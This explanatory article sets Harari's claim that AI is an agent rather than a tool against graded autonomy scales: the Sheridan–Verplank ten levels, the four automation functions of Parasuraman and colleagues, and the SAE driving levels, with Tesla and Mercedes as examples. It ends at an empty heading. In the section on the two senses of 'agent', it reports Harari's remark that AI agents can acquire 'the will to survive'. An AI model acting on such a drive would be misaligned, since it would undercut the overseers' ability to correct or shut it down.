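# Graded scales of machine autonomy and the claim that AI is an agent, not a tool

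## The claim that AI is an agent and not a tool

Machine autonomy is the extent to which a machine operates without human involvement. Engineers have graded it in numbered levels since 1978, and there are now separate scales for cars, AI systems and other machines. Engineers and regulators can use these levels to state how much of a job the machine does and how much a person still does.

A popular claim about artificial intelligence (AI) divides inventions into tools and agents, with no levels in between. It holds that every earlier invention was a tool, which did nothing until someone used it, and that AI is the first agent, which makes decisions by itself. Its best-known advocate is Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens* and, in 2024, *Nexus*, a history of information networks. The claim matters because people who estimate the dangers of AI often reason from what happened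 with earlier technologies, and that record may be a poor guide if AI is the first of a new kind.

### Harari's wording

Harari contrasted AI with Gutenberg's printing press in *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post about *Nexus* for the bookseller Barnes & Noble. The press could copy the Bible, but it could not write a new commentary on it or compose a new holy book. Harari concluded that AI is an agent because it can do both. In a June 2025 interview with The Wall Street Journal, *'Sapiens' Author Yuval Noah Harari on the Promise and Peril of AI*, he said that AI is an agent because it decides things "independently of us", and that it can also invent ideas, learn and change. He said that an AI weapon, unlike an atom bomb, can pick its target and design a more powerful bomb.

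At Davos in January 2026, Harari compared AI to a knife. A person holding an ordinary knife decides what to do with it, but AI, in the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), is a knife that decides for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. He gave a less quoted but better example later in the talk. Various countries treat corporations, rivers and certain Hindu gods as legal persons, able to own property or sue. Until now this has been a fiction, because human executives or trustees made every decision for them. Harari said AIs will soon be able to manage a bank account or file a lawsuit without a human making the decisions.

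This form of the claim is the strongest because it needs no theory of machine minds. Before AI, every use of a device could be traced back to a person's choice, but the use of an AI system may originate with the machine itself.

The claim has three parts: AI acts by itself, no earlier technology did, and the difference is one of kind. Someone could accept any one of them and reject the others.

Harari usually supports the claim that AI acts by itself with the example of AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. In *Yuval Noah Harari* (Jiménez Barca, 2026), an interview for the newspaper El País, he says the program won by inventing a new way to play. He also gives his plainest definitions there: a tool is something in your hands over which you have full control, and an agent is an entity that makes decisions. These definitions leave out things that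 escape their user's full control without deciding anything, such as a car skidding on ice.

Harari gave a stricter test in the 2026 Tanner Lecture at Linacre College, Oxford. Video Highlight's *AI has hacked the code of human civilization* summarizes the lecture, and Sina's *尤瓦尔·赫拉利最新演讲* (2026) is an abridged text of it in Chinese. Under this test, an agent need not be conscious, but it must be able to learn things its makers do not know and change in ways they could not foresee. A coffee machine that makes a cup at the press of a button fails, however automatic it is. Harari then imagined a machine that has watched its owner for weeks, predicts that the owner wants an espresso and makes one before anyone presses a button. The next day it offers a drink it has invented, the "Bestpresso". He knew of no such machine on the market, but said that AI already far exceeds people in agency and creativity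 in narrow fields such as Go and chess.

Harari also considered the objection that a chess program is not a real agent because it is helpless outside an environment that people built and power for it. He replied that every known intelligence depends on a niche it did not make, and that a human on Mars would fare about as well as a chess program in a jungle. This is a fair answer to the objection that chess programs are dependent, but a weaker answer to the objection that they are narrow, since a person copes with a far wider range of situations than a chess program does.

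The assertion that no earlier technology acted by itself has much less support. Harari said in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine Noema, that every previous technology was a tool in our hands, and gave the printing press and the atom bomb as examples. Elsewhere he added stone implements and the knife. All of these need a person to use them. Thermostats and autopilots are harder cases for the claim, because a thermostat switches the heating on while the household sleeps and an autopilot corrects an aircraft's course with nobody's hands on the controls. Of Harari's examples, only the coffee machine is similar, and he does not count it as an agent because it never learns. He is therefore distinguishing machines that learn from machines that follow a fixed program, which is different from distinguishing machines that act alone from those that need a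 user.

Harari has claimed for years that AI differs in kind from earlier technologies, but his wording has changed. In September 2023, he told a London audience that AI was "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself" (Fortune, 2023). In a December 2024 interview with the IMF (2024), he called it the first *technology* to do so, and in interviews since then he has denied that it is a tool at all. All these versions rely on AI's ability to make decisions, so a reader can ask whether machine decision-making is new, and whether it arrived all at once, without first settling what the word "tool" covers.

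### The reply that AI is a tool

Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School and a visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Harari in *AI is not an agent* (2025), calling his view erroneous but increasingly dominant. Margaryan distinguished three ways of framing AI: as a competitor to people, as a collaborator and as a tool. Margaryan placed Harari's remark in the competitor framing, and also rejected the collaborator framing, because collaborators must be capable of comparable intentional action and moral responsibility, and current AI systems are not.

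The argument rests on a demanding definition of an agent. An agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct ("self-reactiveness") and reflects on itself ("self-reflexivity"). Margaryan wrote in August 2025 that machines are currently incapable of this. By writing "currently", Margaryan concedes that this is a question of fact and that the answer could change. Margaryan also says that AI *should* remain under human control and serve human purposes. That is a claim about what people ought to do, so someone could agree with it and still think that a particular system already acts without much human control.

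Margaryan also worries about responsibility. Citing the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, Margaryan argued that talk of machine agency moves agency to whoever designs and controls the machines, although it appears to move agency from people to the machines themselves. On this view, calling an AI an agent makes it harder to see that a company is responsible for what the AI does.

Harari and Margaryan disagree on most points, but both treat whether AI has agency as a yes-or-no question. In Margaryan's three framings, AI has agency as a competitor or a collaborator and lacks it as a tool. A lecturer at Gresham College (2026) offered an alternative to both answers by comparing AI to a violin or a surgeon's scalpel, an instrument that does not act by itself but still shapes the person who uses it. However, this comparison provides no way to say that one machine has more autonomy than another.

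### The terms, and two senses of "agent"

Several words in this dispute have everyday meanings that overlap. The table fixes one meaning for each.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | A machine's doing, in part or in full, a function that a person did or could do | A dishwasher washes the plates, though a person still loads it |
| Autonomy | The extent to which a system operates without human involvement | A robot vacuum cleaner has more autonomy on a timer in an empty house than under its owner's remote control |
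| Agency | The capacity to act towards goals; sources differ on whether this needs intentions of one's own | A cat finds the kitchen door shut and goes round by the window |
| Capability | What a system can do when tested, whatever it is permitted to do in use | A learner may drive well enough to go alone while the law still requires a supervisor |
| AI agent | In engineering, an AI model with software tools that takes many steps towards a goal; the term does not imply full autonomy | Asked for a train to Leeds on Friday, a program searches timetables, compares fares and fills in the booking form |
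| Level | One ordered step on a published scale of automation or autonomy | Level 3 on a scale for cars and level 3 on a scale for AI systems have no more in common than a size 40 shoe and a size 40 shirt |
| Dimension | One property that a scale grades | For a robot lawnmower, who starts it is one dimension and how many kinds of garden it can handle is another |
| Base rate | How often an outcome occurred among comparable past cases, which together form the reference class | If 50 of 1,000 drivers of the same age had an accident last year, the base rate is 5% |

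Autonomy and capability are the easiest to confuse. A chess program that could beat any human, but only suggests moves to a person who then chooses, has great capability and little autonomy. A timer that has switched on the street lamps for years without anyone touching it is the reverse. Harari's coffee machine example conflates the two, since making the espresso unasked mostly requires autonomy, while inventing a new drink requires capability.

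The word "agent" has a weak sense and a strong one. Engineers use the weak sense, in which the train-booking program is an agent because it takes a goal and works through the steps. They can call it an agent without taking any view about its inner life. Philosophers often use a strong sense, close to Margaryan's, in which an agent has intentions of its own and can reflect on them. The program can book the train even if it meets no part of this stronger definition.

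Harari uses "agent" in a sense somewhere between the two. At Davos he said that AIs have neither a body nor a mind and are obviously not persons, which rules out most of the strong sense. Yet minutes earlier he had said that AI agents can acquire "the will to survive", which sounds much closer to the strong sense. His main argument does not depend on the stronger language. If a system selects a bombing target and no person reviews the choice, the consequences are the same whether or not the system intended anything.

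Distinguishing the senses of "agent" resolves much of the disagreement between Harari and Margaryan. An AI system can make selections that no person made, as Harari holds, and still lack forethought and self-reflection, as Margaryan holds. But the weak sense makes it harder to defend the claim that AI breaks with the past, because some earlier machines may also be agents in that sense. Whether any exact criterion includes the AI systems but excludes autopilots is a question for formal definitions of agency.

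### Autonomy by degrees

A third position is that autonomy comes in degrees. A machine may gather information, propose options, choose one, wait for approval or carry out the action, and people can hand over some of these functions while keeping others. On this view, asking whether a machine is an agent or a tool is like asking whether a person is tall. The answer is clear in extreme cases but not in between, so measuring a machine's autonomy is more useful than calling it either one.

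Harari himself has given an example that neither "agent" nor "tool" fits well. Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025) reports a talk in Tokyo in which he said that many people had expected AI to do the shooting in war, but in recent warfare humans still shoot and AI chooses the targets. Officers once spent days choosing targets, and an AI system now does it in seconds. Accounts differ on what happens next. By one account, a human analyst goes through all the information to confirm the target, and by another, the check takes no more than 30 seconds. The system is not acting alone, because a person fires, but a person who approves a target in half a minute has made little of the decision. A graded description can record who proposed the target, who approved it, how long the review took and who fired.

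The evolutionary biologist Dayk Jang made a similar point in Morning Calm's *Historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2025). Jang said that people can refuse a recommendation, and that a system that finds the best means to a goal has not yet set the goal. Harari answered that recommendations have great and growing power, and gave the example of drivers in Seoul who once learned the routes and now follow an app with little thought. This is a weak defence of a sharp line between agents and tools, because Jang had asked who sets the goal and Harari replied about how much influence the app has, which is a matter of degree. Even the coffee-machine story has stages, since the text on Sina already calls the machine that predicts the espresso "an AI coffee machine" and says the one that invents a drink is *really* AI.

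The graded view shows that "agent" and "tool" are not the only possible answers, but it does not refute Harari. There could still be a sharp change somewhere along the scale, just as water warms gradually and then boils.

### Why the answer bears on base rates

In a conversation in London in October 2026, published by The Nerve as *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), the journalist Maria Ressa remarked that people often compare AI to previous technologies. Harari replied that they usually do so to downplay its importance or danger. He said the comparison fails because AIs are agents and not tools, whereas with nuclear energy a human decides between cheap electricity and mass death.

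Harari was resisting a base-rate argument. People can estimate how likely a new technology is to cause a disaster from how often earlier technologies did, and how often people brought the harm under control. In the guest post, Harari gave the enthusiasts' version, that every technology carries risks and people drive cars despite the accidents. He answered that a learner driver finds the brake before the accelerator, and that with AI people are doing the reverse.

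Whether AI is a new kind of thing affects how much people can learn about it from earlier technologies. If it is the first of its kind, earlier technologies may be the wrong reference class, and a reassuring record with cars or printing presses would be weak evidence about AI. The record of autopilots and automatic machinery may still be relevant if AI lies further along the same scale, with some allowance for the distance. Neither possibility settles whether AI is safe or dangerous.

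Harari still reasons from precedent, even though he regards AI as a new kind of technology. In the interview with The Wall Street Journal, he responded to business leaders who had seen little effect from AI so far by comparing it to the railways. In 1835, five years after the line between Manchester and Liverpool opened, a sceptic could have said that trains had changed nothing. In London he argued that no less intelligent entity has ever controlled a more intelligent one, and gave chickens and humans as his example. That argument also relies on a base rate, in this case zero, from a reference class of living creatures. He uses earlier inventions to predict how slowly AI will spread and animals to predict who will be in charge, and each choice of reference class needs its own defence.

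Anyone judging the claim first has to choose what to grade, such as who approves an action or how wide a range of tasks the machine covers, and then place actual machines on a scale for that dimension. The next step is to measure what the machines do, because a placement often reflects what a system was designed or permitted to do, and the system may do more or less than either. One can then look for a break, either a point where the effects of autonomy change abruptly or a property that AI systems have and all earlier machines lacked. It makes sense to weigh the argument itself only after that, including whether an unbroken run of intermediate cases would defeat the claim of a break.

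## Grading a machine by who decides and who acts

The first numbered levels of automation came out of research on underwater vehicles. By the late 1970s divers were working near their maximum safe depth, and engineers wanted to send machines instead. One such machine was the teleoperator, a vehicle with cameras and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. The operator could see little in murky water, the arms were clumsy, and the signals were delayed and noisy.

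In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), the MIT engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank studied how a human and a computer could share the work of operating a machine underwater by remote control. They would have liked a robot that did the whole job alone, but they admitted that nobody had one or knew how to build one, as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues recount in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011).

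They made two proposals that fell short of full autonomy. The first was supervisory control, in which a person gives the machine a task, watches it and steps in when necessary. For example, an operator might tell the arm to take a nut off a bolt, and the computer would turn the nut and pull on it until it came free. The second was a list of ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer, and this list became the standard scale of automation.

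Sheridan and Verplank predicted that computers would replace some of the operator's functions and that the remaining ones would become more demanding, so they did not expect the operator to matter less as computers improved.

### The ten levels

Most people who cite the scale use a shorter wording from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table below paraphrases that wording and applies it to one decision about where an underwater arm should grip a cable.

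| Level | What the computer does | The arm and the cable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator studies the picture, picks a spot and moves the arm |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen marks every spot within reach |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen marks the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen marks one spot, and the operator moves the arm |
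| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The arm grips after the operator presses a button |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The arm grips in ten seconds unless the operator stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The arm grips and reports where |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The arm grips, and the operator can look up where |
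| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The arm grips and reports only what the computer selects |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The arm grips whatever the operator does |

The scale measures different things at different levels. From level 2 to level 4, the computer offers fewer options at each level. If the operator does nothing, the arm stays still at level 5 but moves at level 6. From level 7 to level 9, the computer makes the whole decision and carries it out, and only the operator's knowledge of it varies.

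The change of default between levels 5 and 6 is probably the most important step for anyone worried about machines that act alone. If the operator is distracted, a level 5 machine doesn't act, but a level 6 machine does.

The scale is less useful for the military targeting system that Harari described in Tokyo. There the AI proposes a target and a person fires, which is level 4. It is level 4 whether an officer studies the target for a day or for 30 seconds, because the scale records who makes the final choice, not how much thought they give it.

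### What the short version leaves out

The original table filled three pages. Johnson and colleagues explain that one column showed what the person does and another showed what the computer does, with arrows between them. At one level, the person asks for options, the computer finds them and selects one, the person approves it, and the computer starts the action. A footnote allowed for other combinations. The short version describes only the computer, so readers can easily mistake a list of ways for a person and a computer to work together for a list of kinds of machine.

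The original title also limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step". Level 10 therefore meant that the computer had full control of one step, such as choosing where to grip a cable, not that a vehicle could carry out a whole mission alone. Later researchers dropped this limit and applied the levels to entire systems. Sheridan afterwards said he was surprised at how seriously people had taken the descriptions.

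The wording of some levels also changed between 1978 and 2000. At level 6, the 1978 computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", while the 2000 version gives the person only a restricted time to veto. A machine that gives five seconds' notice fits only the later description. At level 10, the 1978 computer decides whether the job is worth doing and whether to tell anyone, while in 2000 it simply decides everything and ignores the human. The older wording is closer to what people usually mean by an agent, since a machine that can decline a job has some control over its goals.

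### Four functions with a level each

Parasuraman and colleagues did more than shorten the list. They divided a machine's work into four functions and graded each one separately, from fully manual to fully automatic:

1. **Acquiring information.** A garden watering system measures how damp the soil is.
2. **Analysing it.** The system works out that the bed will be dry by tomorrow.
3. **Selecting a decision.** It chooses to water for ten minutes tonight.
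4. **Carrying it out.** It opens the valve.

A gardener could do any of these and leave the rest to the machine, so the machine gets four grades, one for each function, instead of a single number. The ten levels mainly cover the third and fourth functions, because they start with the options and leave out who gathered the information behind them.

The purpose was to help designers decide what to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues told designers to consider first how each choice would affect the performance of the people involved, and then how reliable the automation is and what consequences its mistakes would have.

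### Rating a thermostat, an autopilot and a collision warning

The following ratings apply the four functions to three familiar machines. The autopilot is a basic one that holds an aircraft at a set height and heading. The car's collision-warning system sounds an alarm but cannot brake.

| Function | Thermostat | Autopilot | Collision warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: it senses the room's temperature without help | High: its instruments read height and heading | High: its radar measures the distance to the car ahead |
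| Analysing it | High: it compares the reading with the setting | High: it calculates how far the aircraft has drifted | High: it estimates the time left before a crash |
| Selecting a decision | High: it chooses when to heat, without approval | High for corrections, low for the course, which the pilot sets | Low: the driver chooses whether to brake or steer |
| Carrying it out | High: it switches the boiler on | High: it moves the control surfaces | None: the driver works the pedals and wheel |

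These ratings depend on who performs each function, not on how difficult it is. The thermostat's analysis only compares two numbers, but it gets a high rating because nobody else has to do it. The collision-warning system solves a much harder problem but has a lower profile because it leaves the last two functions to the driver.

A small change to a machine can alter one rating without changing the others. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells the pilots to climb or descend. Because it suggests a specific action, it is at level 4 on the ten-level list, but on most aircraft the pilots still have to fly the manoeuvre. A car that brakes by itself scores high on both decision and action.

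The autopilot's rating is split because "the decision" could mean how far to move the control surfaces, which the autopilot decides, or where the aircraft should go, which the pilot decides. Someone who wanted to show that autopilots are tools would rate the pilot's decision, and someone who wanted to show that they are agents would rate the autopilot's. Both ratings are correct, so a rating is informative only if it specifies which decision was rated.

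The thermostat also shows that rating autonomy with a single number can give odd results. A plain thermostat never reports what it has done, so it is closest to level 10 on the ten-level list. If the manufacturer adds a lamp that lights whenever the heating comes on, the thermostat drops to level 7, though it controls the heating as before.

Much older machines score just as well. The governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the 1780s has two heavy balls that spin with the engine. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. As it slows, they drop and open the valve. No person takes part in any of the four functions. Engineers first used the word "autonomy" for this kind of device, according to *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a study by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense.

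This is strong evidence against the claim that no technology before AI acted by itself. It does not affect Harari's stricter test, because none of the four functions measures learning.

The high scores also depend on how narrow the task is. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues credit the thermostat with an admirable degree of autonomy on its limited task, at least until it goes out of calibration, but add that a household thermostat would be no use as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica.

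Johnson and colleagues took this further with the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 race for driverless vehicles run by the US military's research agency. A vehicle that finished was fully autonomous at following the course, but it could not have gone to a shop and bought groceries. Some of the vehicles that failed could follow a road but could not deal with traffic, so they were fully autonomous at the task of following an empty road. Johnson and colleagues concluded that almost any machine is fully autonomous on a small enough task, so autonomy is a relationship between a machine, a task and a situation. High scores for a thermostat and a driverless car therefore don't show which machine can do more.

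### Objections to a single number

The Defense Science Board advised the US Department of Defense to abandon levels of autonomy. Its task force had reviewed many of the department's own studies of levels and found that they gave designers little help. Much of its argument was against assigning one level to a whole vehicle. A drone may fly between points on a map by itself while a person interprets its camera footage, so it is at two levels at once, and the division of work may change when it lands.

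The task force thought military planners had misread Sheridan. He had offered a way to describe what a person and a machine were each doing at a given moment, and the planners had turned it into a roadmap with each level as a milestone. Designers then concentrated on adding functions to the computer and neglected the people who had to work with it. The task force found that the military often had to fill the gaps with extra staff. It mentioned drone patrols that commonly needed 170 support staff, but attributed this to demand that had outgrown the original design. The figure therefore does not show that the levels caused the problem.

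The same task force described autonomy as a continuum, from a human making every decision to a computer handling many functions while a person supervises from a distance. But it objected to dividing that continuum into fixed steps and putting a whole vehicle on one of them. It wanted designers to record which functions the computer and the person each perform, how this changes during a mission, and what they give up in exchange for more automation.

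Airlines had a similar problem in practice. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on airlines that had given their pilots rigid definitions of automation levels. Several later dropped the definitions, because pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, in many combinations. An aircraft with automatic throttle and manual steering ranks neither above nor below one with manual throttle and automatic steering. This is better evidence than most in this dispute, because the airlines had used the levels before dropping them.

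Another objection is that the word "autonomy" covers two properties. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, freedom from outside control. Self-sufficiency is close to capability. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. A large team of engineers directed them closely because a mistake would have been so expensive. The opposite error is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify.

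Johnson and colleagues point out that a level 6 machine is in the middle of the scale. Yet it is fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency, because it can do all the work, and has no autonomy in the sense of self-directedness if it works only at a person's request.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) separates the level of automation from the level of human control and argues that designers should aim for both to be high. A digital camera can focus and set the exposure automatically while the photographer has full control over what to shoot and when. The ten-level scale cannot represent this combination, because on it more automation always means less human control.

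These objections all count against using a single number for a whole machine, but none shows that the grades within one function are in the wrong order. An engineer could accept them all and still say that the autopilot has more control over the steering than the collision-warning system does.

### Objections to the order of the levels

Johnson and colleagues also doubted whether higher levels always mean more autonomy. A computer that filters the options may have more power than its level suggests if the person has no other way to discover them, even though finding options seems less important than choosing between them.

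Suppose a navigation app at level 3 shows a driver three routes but hides a fourth that the driver would have preferred. Another app, at level 5, proposes a single route and starts navigating only if the driver agrees, but it shows the whole map. The driver may have more control with the second app, although its level is higher.

This objection does affect the ordering, because it applies within the single function of selecting a decision. It is most convincing for the lower levels, where the computer controls what the person considers. The order of levels 5 and 6 is harder to reverse. If two machines are otherwise identical, and the person has the same information about both, the one that needs approval leaves the person more control than the one that acts unless somebody stops it.

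The order of levels 7 to 9 is doubtful for a different reason. These levels rank machines by how little they report, and Johnson and colleagues asked whether starting an action or telling a person about it should count for more. They thought it probably depends on how critical the action is and how important the report is. The lamp on the thermostat makes no practical difference, but a report that a weapon has just fired might give a commander the only chance to prevent a second shot.

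### What people and machines need from each other

Johnson and colleagues' main argument was that even a list in perfect order could leave out what a designer most needs to know. They wanted designers to study interdependence, or what the person and the machine each need from the other. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich made the same argument in 2018, in a journal exchange about levels of automation.

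They illustrated it with a machine at about level 6. In the short list, the computer at this level selects an action and gives the person a chance to stop it. To use that chance well, the person needs to know the computer's reasons and how confident it is. The computer needs information about any limits on what it may do. The person must also watch while the computer works and have a way to stop it, yet even the fuller table of 1978 did not list a stop function.

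Some of these needs are absolute, such as an approval without which nothing can happen. Others are optional but useful, such as a warning that the job is running late. Johnson and colleagues suggest that handling the optional needs well distinguishes great teams from good ones. Levels do not record how well a machine handles them, so two machines at the same level may be very different to work with.

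This criticism shows that a level is an incomplete description, but the numbers and their order still hold. The incompleteness matters more to someone designing a control room than to someone asking whether a machine acts alone. The critics are also a fairly small group, since Bradshaw, Hoffman and Johnson co-wrote both the 2011 and 2013 articles. The Defense Science Board's task force reached similar conclusions from its own review of military projects.

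### The defence of levels

The 2018 exchange filled a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber of North Carolina State University both criticised and defended levels in the opening paper, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Kaber admitted that experiments on how people perform at different levels had given inconsistent results, but wanted to keep levels because they are handy and researchers have nothing better to offer designers. Kaber proposed making them more detailed.

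Mica Endsley and Christopher Wickens, who had both helped to develop the idea, defended levels in the same exchange. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) shows why levels were originally attractive. Engineers had traditionally given each task either to the person or to the machine. Intermediate levels offered a way to keep operators involved, so that they would know what was going on and could take over if something failed.

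Aviation specialists have found such scales useful. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard, lists levels of automation from high to low. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, uses a similar scale for air traffic control. It says that keeping a controller "in the loop" is a matter of degree, and that the real debate is about which level to use.

Jamieson and Skraaning rejected Kaber's defence. They questioned how useful a model could be if it predicted poorly, and argued that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep a faulty idea. Kaber had said that the modelling of levels was in its infancy, and they replied that it had been for 65 years. They also doubted that finer levels would help, since researchers had never collected the large amounts of human performance data that such models need.

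They also described a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling. A speaker whose technical group had been studying levels for several meetings asked whether anyone in the audience found them useful, and nobody said yes. One audience's response is weak evidence, but it fits the airlines' experience.

Much of this disagreement is about prediction. Kaber wanted levels to help designers predict how operators would perform, and Jamieson and Skraaning thought the levels had failed to do so. A scale that fails at this can still accurately describe who approves an action and who carries it out. If the description names the task and grades each function separately, it is enough to establish that a thermostat heats a house without anyone's approval.

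Kaber's other argument was that a major industry had recently chosen to use levels. SAE International, which writes vehicle standards, had adopted a six-level scale for automated driving. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that it remained to be seen whether levels would work better on the road than they had in aircraft and on drilling rigs.

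## Grading a car by the SAE driving levels

SAE International's scale for cars has six levels, numbered 0 to 5, and a set of questions for deciding which one applies. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that engineers usually call J3016, defines the levels. SAE published the first edition in 2014, taking most of the levels from a scale that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had published the year before and adding one at the top.

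The levels cover only what SAE calls the dynamic driving task, which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and reacting to it, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and signalling. Deciding where and when to travel is not part of the task, so even a level 5 car goes where somebody sends it. SAE also avoids the word "autonomous" because, it reasons, the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and obey their users' commands, so they do not govern themselves.

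### Five questions

An engineer can find the level of a driving feature by answering these questions in order until one gives a level.

1. **Does the feature steer or control speed continuously, reacting to the road as it does so?** If it does neither, it is level 0.
2. **Does it do both at once?** If it does only one, it is level 1.
3. **Does it also watch the road and respond to everything that happens there?** If the driver still has to, it is level 2.
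4. **If something fails, can it always bring the car to a safe stop without help?** If a person may have to take over, it is level 3.
5. **Does it work everywhere that a typical driver could reasonably drive?** If it works only in stated conditions, it is level 4. If it works everywhere, it is level 5.

SAE calls the response to a failure the fallback. The term also covers the response when the car is about to leave the conditions the feature was designed for, which SAE calls the operational design domain. These conditions can include road types, speeds, weather, times of day and a geographic boundary.

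| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver does one, feature does the other | Driver | Driver | Stated conditions |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Feature | Driver | Driver | Stated conditions |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Feature | Feature | A person who is ready to take over | Stated conditions |
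| 4 | High driving automation | Feature | Feature | Feature | Stated conditions |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Feature | Feature | Feature | Wherever a person could drive |

Some features that brake or control speed are still level 0. Automatic emergency braking is level 0 because it acts only for a moment. Ordinary cruise control is also level 0 because it holds a set speed regardless of the car in front. Adaptive cruise control is level 1 because it slows down to keep its distance.

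Ordinary cruise control would score about as high as a thermostat on the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues. It scores zero on the SAE scale because SAE grades the much larger task of driving, and holding a speed is too small a part of that task to count.

### Steps of unequal size

A level 2 feature controls both steering and speed, whereas a level 1 feature controls only one of them. The driver's job hardly changes, because the driver must still watch the road, notice what the feature has missed and correct it at once.

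The job of watching the road passes from the driver to the system between levels 2 and 3. SAE then calls the person a "fallback-ready user" instead of a "driver". This person may look away but must respond if the car signals for help or has an obvious fault, such as a burst tyre. SAE compares the role to hearing a fire alarm, which people can do without watching the alarm.

At level 4 the person is a passenger and does none of the driving. Level 5 differs only in removing the limits on where the car can go. SAE acknowledges that it combined two separate dimensions, who does the driving and where the feature works, into one scale for simplicity.

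The SAE levels are ordered, since a feature at each level does everything the level below does and more, but responsibility for watching the road passes from the person to the system between levels 2 and 3. A person who reads a newspaper in the driver's seat is therefore neglecting their role at level 2 but not at level 3. SAE describes these roles as technical and leaves legal liability to the law.

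SAE calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal" because a higher number does not mean that a feature is better, more sophisticated or introduced later. Its example is the driverless airport shuttle, which runs on a fixed course behind barriers. Such shuttles have operated at level 4 for decades, while a level 3 feature that handles open roads and bad weather needs far more advanced technology. Like Watt's governor, the shuttles worked without an operator before modern AI, but only because their surroundings were so simple.

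The levels are also discrete. SAE says it is incorrect to rate a feature at 2.5 or 4.7, or to call a very good level 3 feature a "partial" level 4. Suppose a feature can stop itself safely in 99% of emergencies. Somebody still has to be ready for the other 1%, so it is level 3. Improving the figure to 99.9% makes the car safer, but that person still can't go to sleep. The feature can improve gradually, but the person's duty stays the same until the maker no longer relies on anyone to take over.

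SAE assigns levels to driving features rather than whole vehicles. One car might have level 1 adaptive cruise control, a level 2 motorway assistant, a level 3 feature for traffic jams and a level 4 feature that parks the empty car. The level in use at any moment depends on which feature is switched on. Grading by feature addresses the Defense Science Board's complaint about assigning a whole vehicle to one level.

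### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", as sold in the United States, is level 2. It passes the second question because it steers and controls speed together, but fails the third because the driver has to watch the road.

How often people use a feature doesn't affect its SAE level. Some owners use Tesla's Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), but it is still level 2, and the driver is responsible throughout.

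The name "Full Self-Driving" has misled people about this. In October 2026, Germany's transport ministry objected that the system does not take over the full driving task and that the driver must pay attention at all times, which restates the third question. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla now calls the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. Tesla has not changed the American name. On its German page, it still promises that the car will drive its owner "almost anywhere" under active supervision.

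Tesla also plans to let customers' cars drive unsupervised. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the company now aims to do this in the second quarter of 2027, and only for cars that join its robotaxi fleet, which works inside fixed zones. If the cars can handle their own failures there, the same car will have a level 4 feature inside the zone and a level 2 feature outside it.

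### Mercedes Drive Pilot

Drive Pilot, which Mercedes launched in the United States in late 2023, was the first level 3 system on sale there. It drove the car on motorways under specified conditions while the person in the driver's seat looked elsewhere. Carscoops described drivers watching a film. The system worked at up to 95 km/h in Germany but only 60 km/h in the United States. The person had to take over when the car signalled, which made the system level 3 rather than level 4.

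In January 2026, Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Mercedes had temporarily scrapped Drive Pilot. The revised S-Class, the company's flagship saloon, no longer came with level 3, according to heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*. However, SAE Media's *Mercedes Unveils S-Class Amidst Celebrating 140 Years* reported that level 3 would be available in the car by the end of the year.

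In the United States, Mercedes replaced Drive Pilot with a system it calls "Level 2++", according to WardsAuto. This is not an SAE level. The driver still has to supervise the car, so the system is level 2 however capable it is. Mercedes is also developing a level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h) and testing a level 4 robotaxi in Abu Dhabi.

The withdrawal also illustrates SAE's point that the levels do not set the order in which systems are deployed. Driverless taxis were carrying passengers in American cities while a leading carmaker went back from level 3 to level 2.

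### Waymo and its remote staff

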